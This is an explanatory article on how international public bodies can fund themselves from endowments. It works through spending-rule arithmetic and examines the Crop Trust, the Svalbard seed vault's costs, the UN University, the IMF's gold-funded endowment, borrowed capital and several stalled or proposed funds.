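# Endowment financing for international public bodies

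## What an endowed international body is

An endowed international body is an organisation of states that pays for some or all of its work from the returns on invested capital. It receives a large sum once, invests it, and spends a small part of the value each year. Universities and charitable foundations have run this way for centuries, but the model is uncommon among international organisations, most of which rely on annual contributions from governments. The clearest working example is the Global Crop Diversity Trust (Crop Trust), which helps preserve the world's collections of crop seeds. The United Nations University in Tokyo and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, also have endowments.

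The arrangement is of interest well beyond seeds because a state that supplies a large share of an organisation's yearly funding can threaten to withdraw it. Most bodies can tolerate that threat, but it is more serious for an inspectorate that has to check on its own funders. A proposed organisation to verify that states and companies keep to an agreement on AI would be an inspectorate of this kind.

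### Four ways to pay

Assessed contributions are membership dues. States agree on a scale and each owes its share, as with the regular budget of the United Nations. Voluntary contributions are whatever states, foundations or companies choose to give, often for a specified purpose. The World Food Programme relies on them entirely. Fees come from the users of a service. The World Intellectual Property Organization, for example, gets most of its income from applicants who use its international patent and trademark systems. The fourth kind of funding is income from capital, and a body that relies on it substantially is an endowed body.

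In practice, these routes differ in who has to decide, and how often. A state that does not pay its dues is breaking an obligation, but the other members have few ways to collect. Under the UN Charter, a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but there are few other penalties. A voluntary donor can stop giving. Fees depend on thousands of customers instead of a few treasuries, which suits an organisation that sells something people want, but an inspectorate is unlikely to do so. With capital, the donor decides once, and after that the yearly income depends on markets and the organisation's own rules.

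### The vocabulary, with one example

Suppose a donor gives a new organisation $100 million to invest for the long term. This original contribution is the principal, which does not include anything the money later earns. The organisation adopts a spending rule, a formula that sets how much it may take out each year. If the rule is 4% of the fund's value, the organisation takes out $4 million in the first year to pay for its work, and this sum is called the payout.

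Prices rise by 2% a year, so the fund must stand at $102 million after the payout to buy as much next year as it does now. To do that, it must earn $6 million on its $100 million, so that it can spend $4 million and keep $2 million to match the rise in prices. The important figure is the real return, which is the 6% return less 2% inflation, or 4%. The next payout is 4% of $102 million, or $4.08 million, which buys what $4 million bought the year before.

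Now let the fund earn only 4% before inflation. After the payout it is back at $100 million, and the accounts look healthy, because nobody has touched the principal. But the payout stays at $4 million while prices go on rising, and after ten years it buys only what $3.3 million buys today. A promise never to spend the principal is thus weaker than it sounds: a fund can keep it to the letter and still shrink. (Many spending rules also apply their percentage to an average of several years' values, so that one bad year on the markets does not cut the budget all at once.)

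A reserve differs from an endowment, though both are money set aside. An organisation holds a reserve to get through a late payment or an overspend, and expects to top it up afterwards. The reserve can cover costs for months, perhaps a year or two, but the organisation does not plan to fund itself from the earnings.

A spend-down fund is capital that the organisation plans to spend, together with its returns, over a fixed number of years. At the same 4% real return, $100 million would support about $12.3 million a year in today's prices for ten years, after which the fund would be empty. That is about three times what the endowment pays each year, and a spend-down fund is probably the better use of the money for work with an end date. A body with permanent duties can use one only if it is willing to ask its donors for more when the money runs out.

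### What an endowment is supposed to fix

If one state provides a quarter of a body's $4 million budget, each year it can pay in full, pay in November instead of January, pay half, or signal that it would pay more readily if the body dropped a certain programme. Withholding means refusing or delaying money that a state owes or has promised, in order to apply pressure. It can work even when it is rare, because staff who know that next year's salaries depend on one finance ministry can tell which findings would put that money at risk.

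If the same state had given $25 million at the outset, the gift would still provide $1 million a year under a 4% rule, and no parliament or ministry would need to approve the money again. The state could not stop the payments merely by changing its mind.

The Crop Trust argues for its endowment on a different ground, the need to prevent interruptions in funding, whatever the motive. Stored seeds slowly lose the ability to germinate, so someone has to keep testing and regrowing them, and the Trust warns in its audited accounts for 2025 that even a brief disruption in funding can put material at risk of permanent loss. Its endowment is designed to protect the work from neglect rather than attack. Few governments have a reason to cut a seed collection's budget, but some would have a strong reason to cut an inspectorate's, so the Trust's uneventful history is only weak evidence of how well an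 endowment would withstand a deliberate attack.

### The Crop Trust

The Trust was founded as an independent organisation under international law in October 2004, when seven states signed its Establishment Agreement. Twenty-eight countries have now signed it. The Trust has no parent organisation or shareholders. An Executive Board governs it from Bonn, where the German government provides rent-free premises. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of 56 full-time staff, which is very few for an international organisation.

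Its business is genebanks. A genebank is a collection of seeds or living plant material that breeders and researchers can draw on, for instance when they need a wheat that resists a new disease. According to the Crop Trust's online report on 2025, the endowment stood at $398 million at the end of that year. Donors, nearly all of them governments, had contributed $297 million of principal. The remaining $101 million or so is return that the Trust has left in the fund after payouts and fees. (A separate fund in euros holds the proceeds of a German loan, which the Trust has to repay, and the $398 million leaves it out.)

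In 2025 the Trust took $10.0 million from the endowment. It spent about $7.8 million on programmes, chiefly long-term support for thirteen genebanks, and $2.3 million on communications, donor relations and general management. The largest beneficiary has been CGIAR, a partnership of agricultural research centres that hold many of the most important international collections. The Trust has so far allocated about $101 million to long-term grants with CGIAR.

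Total spending in 2025, however, was $21.2 million, and the endowment covered only 47% of it, even though the Crop Trust is the standard example of an endowed international body. Another $8.9 million came from grants that donors had tied to particular projects, and the last $2.3 million came from unrestricted money, including a small amount from service fees. The Trust's accounts show no membership dues. They also show that Norway's development agency supplied nearly three quarters of the year's grant revenue. If Norway stopped giving, the genebanks' long-term support would continue, but many of the projects would end unless another donor funded them.

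### Who pays for the Svalbard vault

Most people who know of the Crop Trust know it through the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a cold store 120 metres inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic. Genebanks send duplicates of their seeds there in case something happens to the originals. Neither the Trust nor Norway covers all of the vault's running costs, although many people believe that the Trust's endowment does. Inf'OGM, a French information service on seeds and genetically modified organisms, reports that the Trust funds day-to-day operations and Norway owns the vault. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Seeds remain depositors' property*, last updated in 2015, describes the vault as "fully funded" by the Norwegian government.

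Norway owns the vault. Genebanks sign the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021) before they send seeds. The agreement refers to another one, on management and long-term funding, between the ministry, the Crop Trust and the Nordic Genetic Resource Centre (NordGen). NordGen, the genebank that the Nordic countries share, runs the vault from day to day.

NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* has the accounts. Running the vault cost 3.78 million Swedish kronor in 2025, or about €350,000. The money came from these places:

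| Source | Swedish kronor, 2025 | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's agriculture ministry | 1,729,887 | 46% |
| Crop Trust | 1,570,465 | 42% |
| NordGen | 114,869 | 3% |
| Working capital fund | 367,990 | 10% |

(The shares do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) If only the three partners' payments are counted, the Trust's share rises to 46% and the ministry's to 51%. The working capital fund is a reserve in the sense given above. It shows how briefly a reserve can cover shortfalls, since it ended the year with 272,456 kronor, too little to cover a second shortfall of the same size.

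These sums pay for people, seed handling, the database, an advisory panel and a fair amount of publicity, but not for the building. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *10 year technical and financial report 2007* (2017) describes the ministry as the main funder and says it provides the facility through a long-term rental and maintenance agreement with Statsbygg, the Norwegian state's property agency. Upgrades are also expensive. The Norwegian government's *The government proposes to allocate 100 million NOK* (2018) describes that sum as only a start-up grant for technical improvements. It was worth about €10 million at the time, nearly thirty times what NordGen spent on running the vault in 2025. With the building included, the Trust's share of the total cost must be far below 42%.

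The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Purpose operations and organisation* states that genebanks deposit seeds free of charge and remain their owners.

A government that gives capital to the Crop Trust is mostly paying for working genebanks rather than the Svalbard vault. The Trust's payment to NordGen for the vault works out at roughly €145,000 ($160,000), less than 2% of the 2025 payout. The Trust also funds the preparation and shipment of seeds from developing countries to Svalbard, according to its website, but much of that work runs through a project that Norway pays for, outside the endowment.

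### Two other endowments

The United Nations University is the older case. The UN General Assembly approved its charter in December 1973. According to the university's *About UNU*, the Japanese government made the start possible by offering headquarters in Tokyo and $100 million for an endowment fund, and academic work began in September 1975. The university now has 13 institutes in 12 countries. The $100 million is the founding pledge in 1970s dollars, not the fund's present value.

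The IMF earns most of its income from charges on its loans. Its endowment supplements that income and was built from the IMF's own assets, without a donor. Under the rules in the IMF's *Review of the Investment Account and Trust Assets Investment Strategy* (2022), its investments are meant to provide income for running costs and make its sources of income more varied. The Endowment Subaccount, which is part of the Investment Account, has a long-term target of a 3% real return in US dollars. Each financial year the IMF decides whether to spend the Investment Account's income, reinvest it or keep it in the account. An endowment can therefore free a body from asking outsiders for money every year, but the body may still face internal disputes each year over how to use the income.

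| Body | Founded | Size of the endowment | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop Trust | October 2004 | $398 million at the end of 2025 | Long-term support for genebanks, part of the Svalbard vault's running costs, some of the Trust's own overheads |
| United Nations University | Charter approved December 1973 | $100 million (Japan's founding pledge) | Research and postgraduate teaching |
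| IMF | 1945; rules for the investment account adopted in 2013 | No fixed size under the rules | The IMF's running costs |

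## How much capital a budget requires

Once founders know the yearly budget, they can find the capital with a single division. Suppose the body needs B dollars a year in constant prices, and its spending rule lets it take out a share s of the fund each year. The fund, E, has to be large enough that E × s equals B, so:

E = B / s

A budget of $100 million a year requires an endowment of $3.33 billion at a payout rate of 3%, $2.5 billion at 4% and $2 billion at 5%. Going from 3% to 5% saves the donors $1.33 billion, more than thirteen years of the budget. Founders will be tempted to set a high rate because they can make this saving by changing one number in the rules.

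Founders can choose the payout rate but not the return. If they raise $2 billion and pay out 5% of the fund each year, the first payout is $100 million. If the fund then earns a real return of only 4% after fees, the payout after 25 years will be worth $78 million in today's money. If the body instead withdrew $100 million in today's money every year, the fund would be empty in 41 years. A permanent body therefore cannot pay out more than its real return. The calculations below mostly use 4%, which is the Crop Trust's own assumption, and a later section discusses whether a fund can earn that much.

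### When costs rise faster than prices

So far the budget has risen only with general inflation. In practice salaries tend to outpace prices over the decades, and the work itself may expand. Call the yearly growth of costs above inflation g, and the real return r. By the end of the first year the fund has grown to E × (1 + r), and the body takes out B. Next year's budget will be larger by g, so the money left in the fund has to be larger by g too:

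E × (1 + r) − B = E × (1 + g)

Rearranging this gives B = E × (r − g), and so:

E = B / (r − g)

The first year's payout can be only r − g of the fund, where r is the rate of return and g is the budget's growth rate, because the rest of the return must be reinvested to cover future budget increases. At a 4% return, a $100 million budget that grows by 1% a year needs $3.33 billion. If it grows by 2%, it needs $5 billion, twice the $2.5 billion needed for a constant budget.

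As the growth rate of costs (g) approaches the return on capital (r), the required capital grows without limit. If both are 4%, each future year requires setting aside about $96 million today, however distant that year is. No endowment is large enough to cover the budget forever, because the number of years is unlimited.

This is less alarming for a body that plans only for decades. A $2.5 billion fund sized for constant costs could still cover the full budget for 47 years if costs grew by 1% a year, for 35 years at 2%, and for 26 years at 4%. But a mistake about g takes a long time to show, and most of the people who made it will have retired by then.

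### Capital for a fixed term

A spend-down fund needs only enough capital for a set number of years, n. The first year's budget requires B / (1 + r) today, the second requires B / (1 + r)², and so on. Adding up n of these terms gives:

E = B × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

A fund that earns 4% a year and is spent down over 25 years needs 15.6 times the yearly budget, since (1 − 1.04^−25) / 0.04 = 15.6. A perpetual endowment needs 25 times. On a $100 million budget, that is $1.56 billion instead of $2.5 billion. The extra $938 million in the perpetual endowment pays for the budget after year 25, because it would grow at 4% to the required $2.5 billion by then.

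The saving from funding a fixed term instead of perpetuity shrinks quickly as the term gets longer. Funding fifty years costs 21.5 times the annual budget, so donors willing to pay for that long might as well pay for perpetuity.

| Real return | Constant costs, perpetual | Costs growing 1% a year, perpetual | Costs growing 2% a year, perpetual | Constant costs, 25 years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
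| 3% | $3.33 billion | $5.00 billion | $10.00 billion | $1.74 billion |
| 4% | $2.50 billion | $3.33 billion | $5.00 billion | $1.56 billion |
| 5% | $2.00 billion | $2.50 billion | $3.33 billion | $1.41 billion |

(All figures are for a budget that starts at $100 million a year.)

A spend-down fund also depends less on market returns. If founders lowered their expected return from 4% to 3%, they would need another $833 million for a perpetual endowment with constant costs, but only another $179 million for the 25-year fund.

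### The Crop Trust's $850 million

The Crop Trust uses the simplest of these formulas. It wants $34 million a year, assumes that its investments will earn 4% above US inflation, and divides 34 by 0.04 to get $850 million. The Crop Trust's *Future Funding of CGIAR Genebanks* (2018) breaks the target into three parts:

| Purpose | Yearly cost | Capital at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| International collections under Article 15 of the Plant Treaty | $20 million | $500 million |
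| National collections of global significance | $10 million | $250 million |
| Support for the wider system, including the Trust's secretariat | $4 million | $100 million |

Article 15 of the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty) deals with collections that international institutions hold for everyone's use. In 2006 the CGIAR centres signed agreements under this article that oblige them to keep their collections to international standards and make them available. These duties have no end date, so they call for perpetual capital.

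The $500 million is a round number. *Crop Trust Update* (Haga and Lusty 2017), a presentation to CGIAR's management board, gave the yearly cost of the Article 15 collections as $18.5 million, "or about" $500 million of the fund. Dividing $18.5 million by 0.04 gives $462.5 million. Five months later the Trust put the yearly cost at approximately $20 million, which does give $500 million. CGIAR was already using the $500 million target in 2015, so the capital figure may well have come before these cost estimates. The scope may also have changed, since the $20 million includes $0.7 million for programme and management costs. The difference of $1.5 million a year corresponds to $37.5 million of capital.

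The Crop Trust's current financing strategy keeps the total endowment needed at $850 million but divides the income differently. An endowment of $500 million would still pay out $20 million a year, but only $15 million would now go to the international collections, and the rest would go to coordination, awareness-raising and management. The international collections would not get their full $20 million until the endowment reached $625 million. To keep the total the same while coordination and overhead costs rose, the Trust cut the yearly sum for other collections from $10 million to $8 million. The Trust pays out 4% of the fund's average value over the previous twelve quarters, so if the fund had been growing steadily, the full $34 million would arrive about a year and a half after it reached $850 million.

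### Costing the genebanks

All of these targets depend on B, which is harder to estimate than one might expect for a collection of frozen seeds.

Koo, Pardey and Wright estimated in *The economic costs of conserving genetic resources at the CGIAR centres* (2003) that the eleven CGIAR genebanks together cost $5.7 million a year in 2000 prices. They studied five of the centres, which held 87% of the samples, and extrapolated to the others. Storing a seed sample for a year cost less than $1.50 for most crops. But a sample of cultivated rice cost $18.19 in a year when the genebank had to regrow it, against $0.47 in an ordinary year.

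Because the costs are so uneven, Koo and colleagues worked out when each test and each regrowing would fall due and added up their costs in today's money, assuming a 4% real return. They arrived at a fund of $149 million, about 26 times the yearly cost. The perpetual formula gives 26 rather than 25 if the first year's spending comes out at the start of the year instead of the end. The fund could be as small as $100 million with a 6% return and seeds that last longer in storage, but it would have to be $325 million with a 2% return and more frequent regrowing.

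The Trust and CGIAR then commissioned a fuller study from three consultants, Henry Shands, Geoffrey Hawtin and Gordon MacNeil, who reported in 2010. They drew up a common list of tasks, from receiving new samples to shipping seeds to breeders. The centres entered their staff, equipment and running costs in a shared financial model, and the consultants separated recurring costs from one-time costs. CGIAR used their work to put the recurring costs for ten centres at $15.2 million in its funding request for 2011.

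This was nearly three times the earlier estimate, although US consumer prices had risen by only about 30% since 2000. At 4%, the capital required rises from roughly $145 million to $381 million. The collections had grown somewhat, but the consultants attributed a substantial part of the total to overheads that the centres had only recently begun to charge to their budgets, so much of the increase came from better accounting. Founders of a new body should probably expect its budget to rise for the same reason when a host institution stops paying for its buildings, computers and payroll staff.

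The averages also combine crops with very different costs. In the 2010 figures, a barley sample at one centre had a recurring cost of $5.65 a year, while a banana or plantain sample at another cost $652.50 because it must be kept as a plantlet in a test tube. At 4% a year, the barley sample needs $141 of capital and the banana or plantain sample about $16,300. The Crop Trust's *What Will It Cost To Secure Global Diversity Forever?*, written for the public, puts the average at $725 for one crop variety.

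CGIAR (2015) carried the costs forward to $18.46 million for 2016, which is probably where the Trust's $18.5 million came from. In 2020 CGIAR and the Trust set up a panel to look at the costs again. Under the terms of reference in the CGIAR and Crop Trust's *CGIAR-Crop Trust System Level Review of Genebank Costs and Operations* (2020), the panel had to decide which tasks deserved guaranteed money and recommend a sum for each genebank. Its chair, Hawtin, was experienced but not an outsider, since he had co-written the 2010 study and had been the Trust's first interim director.

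### What "essential operations" leave out

The list of tasks from the 2010 study became the definition of "essential operations". The Crop Trust's *Genebank essential operations* (2020), a background paper for the panel, defines these as the minimum activities without which the collections or their use would be at risk. They include storage, germination tests, regrowing, health checks, distribution, data and management. The Trust deliberately excludes collecting new plants, evaluating them for useful traits, most genetic analysis and research on conservation.

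Every $1 million a year that the definition leaves out would need another $25 million of capital, so the boundary matters a great deal. Some examples:

- The consultants did not cost the World Agroforestry Centre's collection. CGIAR later put it at $1.09 million a year, or about $27 million of capital.
- In its 2011 request, CGIAR estimated that training, public relations, networking and similar support cost the genebanks another $3 million or so a year. That would take $75 million.
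- In 2015, CGIAR listed "collective needs" such as shared data systems, replacement equipment and a policy unit, which the endowment would generally not fund. It expected them to fall from $7.7 million in 2017 to about $3 million in 2021. If they stayed at that level, they would take roughly another $75 million.

A one-off cost requires much less capital than an annual cost of the same size, because donors can pay it once, dollar for dollar. The 2010 study found $17.4 million of one-off costs, mostly for clearing backlogs and bringing rescued samples into the collections. Endowing the $3 million a year for training and networking requires more than four times as much money up front.

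There is a decent case for strictly limiting the list of activities an endowment covers. Research and collecting have results and end dates, so project donors will sometimes pay for them. Routine maintenance does not lend itself to project funding, as CGIAR complained in its 2011 request, and an endowment is most useful when it pays for work nobody else wants to fund. Without a strict list, every centre would also have a reason to call its preferred activity essential.

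But the strict list also keeps the cost of running a genebank roughly where it is today, unless someone other than the endowment pays to improve the methods. The Trust notes that doubling the interval between germination tests would, in theory, halve the staff time they take. Genebanks can't safely do this without research on how long seeds last, which the list doesn't count as an essential operation. Similarly, the definition covers keeping plants in liquid nitrogen but not the work of putting them there.

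The target also makes no allowance for growth in real costs. The Trust reports that most of the genebanks' collections have been growing by 1–2% a year. If costs rose by 1% a year above inflation, providing $20 million a year for the Article 15 collections would require an endowment of $667 million instead of $500 million. That estimate is likely too pessimistic, since the Trust also finds that the largest collections do not need many more staff than small ones. Wages are a bigger worry. Koo and colleagues pointed out that conservation is labour-intensive, so the fund would have to be larger if pay rose in the developing countries where many of the genebanks are.

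### What inflation did to the target

The Crop Trust set its $850 million target in 2013, according to its *Completing a Global Task*. Its current strategy gives the same $850 million, and the same $34 million a year, in 2022 prices.

The US consumer price index averaged about 233 in 2013 and about 293 in 2022, a rise of 26%. If the original target was in 2013 prices, matching inflation would have required raising it to about $1.07 billion by 2022, and the yearly $34 million to about $42.7 million. Because $34 million in 2022 bought only what $27 million had bought in 2013, the Trust has in effect cut its target by a fifth by leaving it unchanged.

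The cut might be justified if genebanks had become a fifth cheaper to run in real terms. In 2015 CGIAR projected that the core bill would stay almost flat, at $18.8 million in 2017 and $18.6 million in 2021, as the centres became more efficient. These savings could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it, and the Trust does not explain in its strategy why the figure stayed the same.

A return target of 4% above inflation protects money already in the fund but not money that donors have yet to give. Founders who expect to raise their capital over ten or twenty years would do better to fix the yearly budget in real terms and recalculate the required capital every year, even though a rising fundraising target is harder to sell to donors.

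## Where the capital comes from

At a 4% payout rate, a donor endowing a budget has to hand over 25 years of payments at once, and few treasuries do this willingly. The Crop Trust raised its capital mostly from governments and has also tried borrowing. The United Nations University got its founding capital from the state that wanted to host it, and the IMF sold gold it already owned.

### Gifts from governments

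Governments gave about 96% of the $297 million that the Crop Trust had received for its endowment by the end of 2025. Only a few of them gave much. The donor list that the Crop Trust (2026) published for the end of June 2026 has 28 names on it, and ten of them account for 97% of the gifts:

| Donor | Given to the endowment | Share of gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | $83.2 million | 28% |
| United States | $81.5 million | 27% |
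| Norway | $33.8 million | 11% |
| United Kingdom | $28.3 million | 10% |
| Australia | $20.2 million | 7% |
| Sweden | $11.9 million | 4% |
| Switzerland | $11.0 million | 4% |
| Gates Foundation and UN Foundation | $8.0 million | 3% |
| New Zealand | $6.6 million | 2% |
| Ireland | $4.1 million | 1% |
| Eighteen others | $8.3 million | 3% |

Canada, China, France and Japan are not on the list of endowment donors. Canada has given the Trust $9.0 million, all of it for running costs. Seed companies and their trade associations have given about $3.5 million, a little over 1% of the total. Geoffrey Hawtin, who helped work out what the genebanks cost, gave $50,000, and Egypt and Ethiopia gave $25,000 each.

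The United States gave the Trust $81.5 million before dismantling its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and that money still counts towards the Trust's capital. At 4%, it pays for about $3.3 million of work a year.

New gifts vary widely from year to year. The Trust received $37.7 million for the endowment in 2024, its best year in a decade, and $57,000 in 2025. More than half of the 2024 money was a single gift of $21.0 million from KfW, the German state development bank, for conserving neglected food crops in African genebanks. The payout still rose from $9.2 million in 2024 to $10.0 million in 2025, whereas a body that relied on each year's donations would have had to close programmes.

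### The Crop Trust's missed targets

The Crop Trust held a pledging conference in Washington in April 2016. The United States, then the largest donor according to the Trust's *Pledging Conference Summary*, promised $60 million over five years. Doyle's *Doomsday Vault keepers move to lock up more funding* reports that Germany promised $27 million and Australia $4 million. The Trust said in *Paving Way to Double Endowment* that the meeting had prepared the way for a $300 million fund.

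A pledge paid in instalments over five years gives the body less protection than it seems to, because the donor can still delay or cancel any instalment it has not yet paid.

In 2018 the Crop Trust wanted to reach $500 million by 2022, starting from $225 million. It worked out two scenarios:

- Donors add $50 million a year to the endowment. They also give the genebanks about $40 million over the five years, so that the Trust can withdraw 2% of the fund a year instead of 4%. The endowment reaches $503 million.
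- Donors add $30 million a year and the Trust withdraws the full 4%. The endowment reaches $375 million.

Neither scenario happened. At the end of 2022 the endowment stood at $277 million, according to an external review by the consultancy SRI Executive for the Crop Trust (2025). Markets had fallen sharply that year, but the larger problem was too few gifts. In the decade from 2015 to 2024 the endowment took in $137 million, less than the $150 million that even the second scenario required in five years.

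The next target is $625 million by 2030, and $850 million at some later date. The reviewers judged the 2030 target "challenging", and simple arithmetic supports that judgment. Suppose the $398 million fund earns 7% a year before inflation and pays out 3.5%. Without gifts, it would reach about $473 million by the end of 2030. To reach $625 million, the Trust would need roughly $28 million a year in new gifts, twice its average for 2015–2024. If it raised only that average, the fund would reach about $546 million.

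In the reviewers' survey, 71% of the board and 52% of the staff thought the Trust could reach $850 million. Some staff worried that unrealistic targets would discourage everyone.

This is partly because governments like to choose how their money is spent. In 2018 the Trust complained that they increasingly preferred to tie it to particular activities. In 2017 donors had put money committed to the endowment into a CGIAR fund for current spending instead. Norway, probably the Trust's most loyal supporter, has given $86.0 million for projects and $33.8 million for the endowment. Foundations are reluctant because many are endowments themselves and see little point in moving capital from their own fund to somebody else's.

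But the Trust's fundraising was also weak. The reviewers found no overall strategy for most of 2015–2024, and staff described frequent changes of priority. According to the Crop Trust's *Finance and Investments*, Germany paid for a three-year project, launched in 2021, that included updating the financing strategy. The Trust has since enlarged its external affairs team and set aside $4.5 million of its reserves for a fundraising initiative that runs to 2028. Its record probably makes donors look somewhat less willing to give than they are, though it is hard to tell how much more a better campaign would have raised.

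The Trust has also looked for private money. In 2018 it was working on a bond that governments would repay, a fund whose investors would keep their shares and donate the dividends, and a campaign among coffee companies. It had also taken wealthy prospective donors to the Svalbard vault on a trip led by Martha Stewart. Private capital was still marginal in 2025. The reviewers argued, sensibly, that the financial schemes failed because investors want revenue and a body that gives grants has none. Some other donor therefore has to guarantee or repay the investment, and little would be left for the endowment after costs.

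### A host state pays

Japan provided the United Nations University's capital through a single founding pledge of $100 million. The university gets nothing from the UN's regular budget and relies on investment income for its basic operating expenses, according to its *FAQ on the UNU*.

Matching the pledge today would take over $700 million, because US prices have risen more than sevenfold since 1973. The university still had to raise more money. Its two-year budget for 2002–2003 was $73.5 million, or about $37 million a year, which would have required about $920 million of capital at 4%. By then, 58 governments and 214 other benefactors had promised about $382 million for the endowment, running costs and particular programmes.

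Host states have reasons to pay that other donors lack. They gain prestige and jobs, and much of the endowment's payout returns to the local economy as salaries and rent. Germany, which hosts the Crop Trust, is its largest endowment donor. Founders also find it far easier to persuade one government than many.

Taking capital from the host state makes the body more dependent on it. The host already has influence through its control of buildings, visas and policing, although a headquarters agreement can limit this. The added dependence is tolerable for a university, but an inspectorate with a duty to inspect its host would do better to raise at least part of its capital elsewhere.

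### The IMF's gold

The IMF has held gold since the 1940s. Its founding members had to pay at least a quarter of their initial contributions in gold, as two researchers at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, write in IPS's *It’s Time to Unbury the IMF’s Hidden Gold*. In 2009 and 2010 the IMF sold about an eighth of its gold.

The IMF had planned on selling its gold at $850 an ounce but got an average of $1,144, which brought the profit to 6.85 billion special drawing rights (SDR), according to its *Partial Distribution of the General Reserve Attributed to Windfall Gold Sale Profits* (2012). An SDR, the unit the IMF counts in, was worth about $1.50 at the time. The Executive Board divided the profit in two.

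From its gold sales, the IMF kept SDR 4.4 billion for the endowment, which is the profit it would have made if the gold had sold at $850 an ounce. The Board put this money in a special reserve, from which the IMF cannot make distributions to members. At the endowment's target real return of 3%, this amount provides SDR 132 million a year, or about $200 million at the 2012 exchange rate.

The other SDR 2.45 billion was the windfall from the higher price, and it went into the general reserve. The Board can decide, by a 70% majority of the votes, to distribute that reserve to members. In 2012 IMF staff proposed distributing SDR 700 million of it, on condition that members promised to give at least 90% back as subsidies for loans to poor countries. They chose this indirect method because the IMF's general resources belong equally to all members, so the IMF could not give part of those resources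 only to the poorest. The IMF later distributed the remaining SDR 1.75 billion of the windfall in the same way.

The endowment received 64% of the profit. Once the price had risen above the planned price, the extra money was open to other claims, and the endowment got none of it. Founders who hope to capitalise a body from an asset sale should probably agree in advance who gets any surplus.

The sale itself needed 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so no gold sale can go ahead without its consent. US law also requires Congress to authorise the American vote, which it did in 2009. The United States therefore had a veto over the creation of the endowment's capital, but it cannot block later decisions that need only 70% unless other members with about 13.5% of the votes join it.

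The IMF still holds 90.5 million ounces of gold, which it values in its books at roughly $48 an ounce. In October 2025, when the market price passed $4,000, this gold was worth more than $360 billion. The think-tank researchers wanted the IMF to sell some of it to support developing countries, and they saw no good reason for the United States to object. They may be right about the economics, but the United States could use its veto without a good reason. A newly founded body could not raise capital this way because it would have no gold to sell.

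### Borrowed capital

A body can also borrow money, invest it and keep the difference. If it borrows L at an interest rate c and earns a return of r, its yearly income is:

L × (r − c)

In October 2017, the Crop Trust borrowed €50 million from KfW to invest, for 15 years at 1.39%. The loan was large relative to the Trust's endowment, which was then worth $207 million, according to KfW Development Bank's *Preserving the genetic diversity of crops* (2017). The Trust expected to earn about 3%, which would have left a margin of around €800,000 a year while the whole loan was outstanding. Grants from Germany and the Netherlands towards the interest cut the effective rate to 0.50% and raised the expected margin to €1.25 million. By comparison, a €50 million gift would provide €2 million a year at a 4% payout rate, with nothing to repay.

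The Trust kept the borrowed money in a separate euro fund so that exchange rate changes could not leave it unable to repay. At the end of 2025 it still owed €33 million, against investments worth €38.6 million, according to the Crop Trust's *Finance and Investment*. The board had decided the month before to repay the loan early. By the end of June 2026, the Trust's funding totals no longer included the loan, and its list of endowment donors had a new entry of $5.47 million, labelled "Investment Gains from Loan".

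This gain includes the German and Dutch subsidy, grants worth about $4.8 million that had gone into the same euro fund. Without them, borrowing €50 million for more than eight years added well under $1 million to the endowment. (The Trust may have drawn some income from the euro fund in earlier years, though it drew none in 2024 or 2025.) Germany and the Netherlands could have given the $4.8 million directly and achieved nearly the same result.

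The disappointing margin is probably due to bonds. They made up about 95% of the euro fund at the end of 2025, and their prices fell steeply in 2022. The Trust could have held more shares and expected a higher return, but then it might have had to repay KfW out of its donors' capital after a crash. Any body that borrows to build an endowment has to choose between a thin margin and this risk. The Trust also limits its borrowing to a percentage of the endowment. The German loan used up that allowance, and the Trust put aside a similar idea from CDP, Italy's state investment bank.

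Brazil has since applied the same principle on a far larger scale. In November 2025, at the UN climate conference in Belém, it launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility to pay tropical countries for keeping their forests standing. The plan is to raise $25 billion from governments, borrow another $100 billion from private investors, and invest all of it at a higher return than the investors demand. After paying its investors, the facility would give the remainder to forest countries, at a target rate of about $4 a hectare. Governments promised less than $7 billion around the time of the conference.

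The governments' capital takes the first losses, which makes the bonds safe enough to sell at a low interest rate. This structure raises four private dollars for every public one, but it also makes the payout much more sensitive to markets. If the facility earns 3 percentage points more than it pays on its whole $125 billion, it has $3.75 billion a year for forests. If its return falls by one point, the payments to forest countries fall by a third. An ordinary endowment with a 4% spending rule would barely have to change its payout in the first year. This kind of leverage would therefore be a poor substitute for gifts in funding a body with a permanent staff.

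### Funds that stalled or filled slowly

In *An Agenda for Peace* (1992), UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali proposed a United Nations Peace Endowment Fund, with an initial $1 billion from both assessed and voluntary contributions. The income would pay the first costs of new peacekeeping operations. Peacekeeping was then costing close to $3 billion a year. At a 4% payout rate, the fund would have provided $40 million a year.

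In 1993 an independent group led by the bankers Shijuro Ogata and Paul Volcker published *Financing an Effective United Nations*. It recommended a $400 million revolving reserve for peacekeeping, which members would fill through three yearly assessments. The UN could spend the whole reserve to start missions and refill it when members paid their shares. For start-up costs this is a better design than the endowment, since it makes ten times as much money available from less than half the capital. The UN already had a smaller revolving reserve, created by the General Assembly in December 1992. The UN never set up the endowment.

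In 2016, African heads of state decided to put $400 million into the African Union's Peace Fund by 2020 so that mediation and peace operations would rely less on foreign donors. To raise the money, they agreed on a 0.2% levy on eligible imports, which in principle spares finance ministers a fresh decision every year. But each state had to introduce and collect the levy itself, which made it not much more reliable than dues, and only a minority introduced it in the first few years. The fund held roughly half the target at the original deadline, and the rest came in slowly.

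In September 2025, Pacific leaders signed a treaty to establish the Pacific Resilience Facility, to fund grants that help small island communities prepare for disasters and climate change. The facility is to invest its capital and make the grants from the returns. Its first target was $500 million, and pledges at the time of the treaty came to about a third of that, including A$100 million from Australia and US$50 million from Saudi Arabia. Although its members wrote the rules, the facility will depend on outsiders for its capital because the islands could not have raised such sums on their own.

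The largest proposal came from the World Health Organization (WHO). In February 2025, three weeks after President Trump announced that the United States would leave WHO, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told journalists that he wanted a $50 billion endowment. Bloomberg's *WHO eyes $50b endowment fund to fill looming US gap* (2025) calls the idea "early-stage" and says he gave no details of how WHO would create the fund. Devex's *WHO chief eyes idea of a $50B endowment fund* reports that he expected the fund to generate 3% to 5% a year, or $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion.

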